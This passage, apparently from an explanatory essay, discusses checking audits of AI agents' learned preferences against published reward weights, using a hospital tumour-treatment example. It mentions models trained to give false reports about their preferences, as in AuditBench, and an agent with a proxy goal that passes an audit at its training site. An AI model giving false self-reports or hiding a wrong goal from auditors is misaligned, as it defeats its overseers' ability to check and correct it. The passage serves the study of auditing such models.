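Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models examine their own decision-making. Training may instead have stored a description of the preferences alongside the preferences, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also argues. Later training could then change the models' choices without updating that description. A model can also learn to give false reports, as the targets in AuditBench did, so an auditor would need to check the reports against choices.

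### Using a published reward to check the audit

Published weights show exactly what an agent was rewarded for. An audit can find behaviour that nobody wrote into the reward, but its results have a margin of error and apply only to the kinds of cases the auditor tested.

Suppose a hospital publishes weights of −0.7 on the tumour and −0.3 on side effects, but an audit of the trained agent gives −0.4 and −0.6. Either the agent learned a different trade-off or the audit is wrong. The hospital can check which only because it knows the reward. It can run the same audit on decisions that it knows are best under the published weights. If the audit returns −0.7 and −0.3 for those decisions, the agent probably learned a different trade-off. If it returns −0.4 and −0.6 again, the audit is probably wrong.

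For a language model, developers cannot calculate the best possible response, but they could have the model write many responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. They could also train test models with chosen preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that an open model trained towards preset levels of risk tolerance made choices that closely matched them.

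Agreement between the audit and the published weights is also weaker evidence that the agent has the right goal than it seems. The agent that learned to treat patients from scanner A would pass an audit at the hospital where it trained, because it makes the same decisions there as an agent with the right goal.
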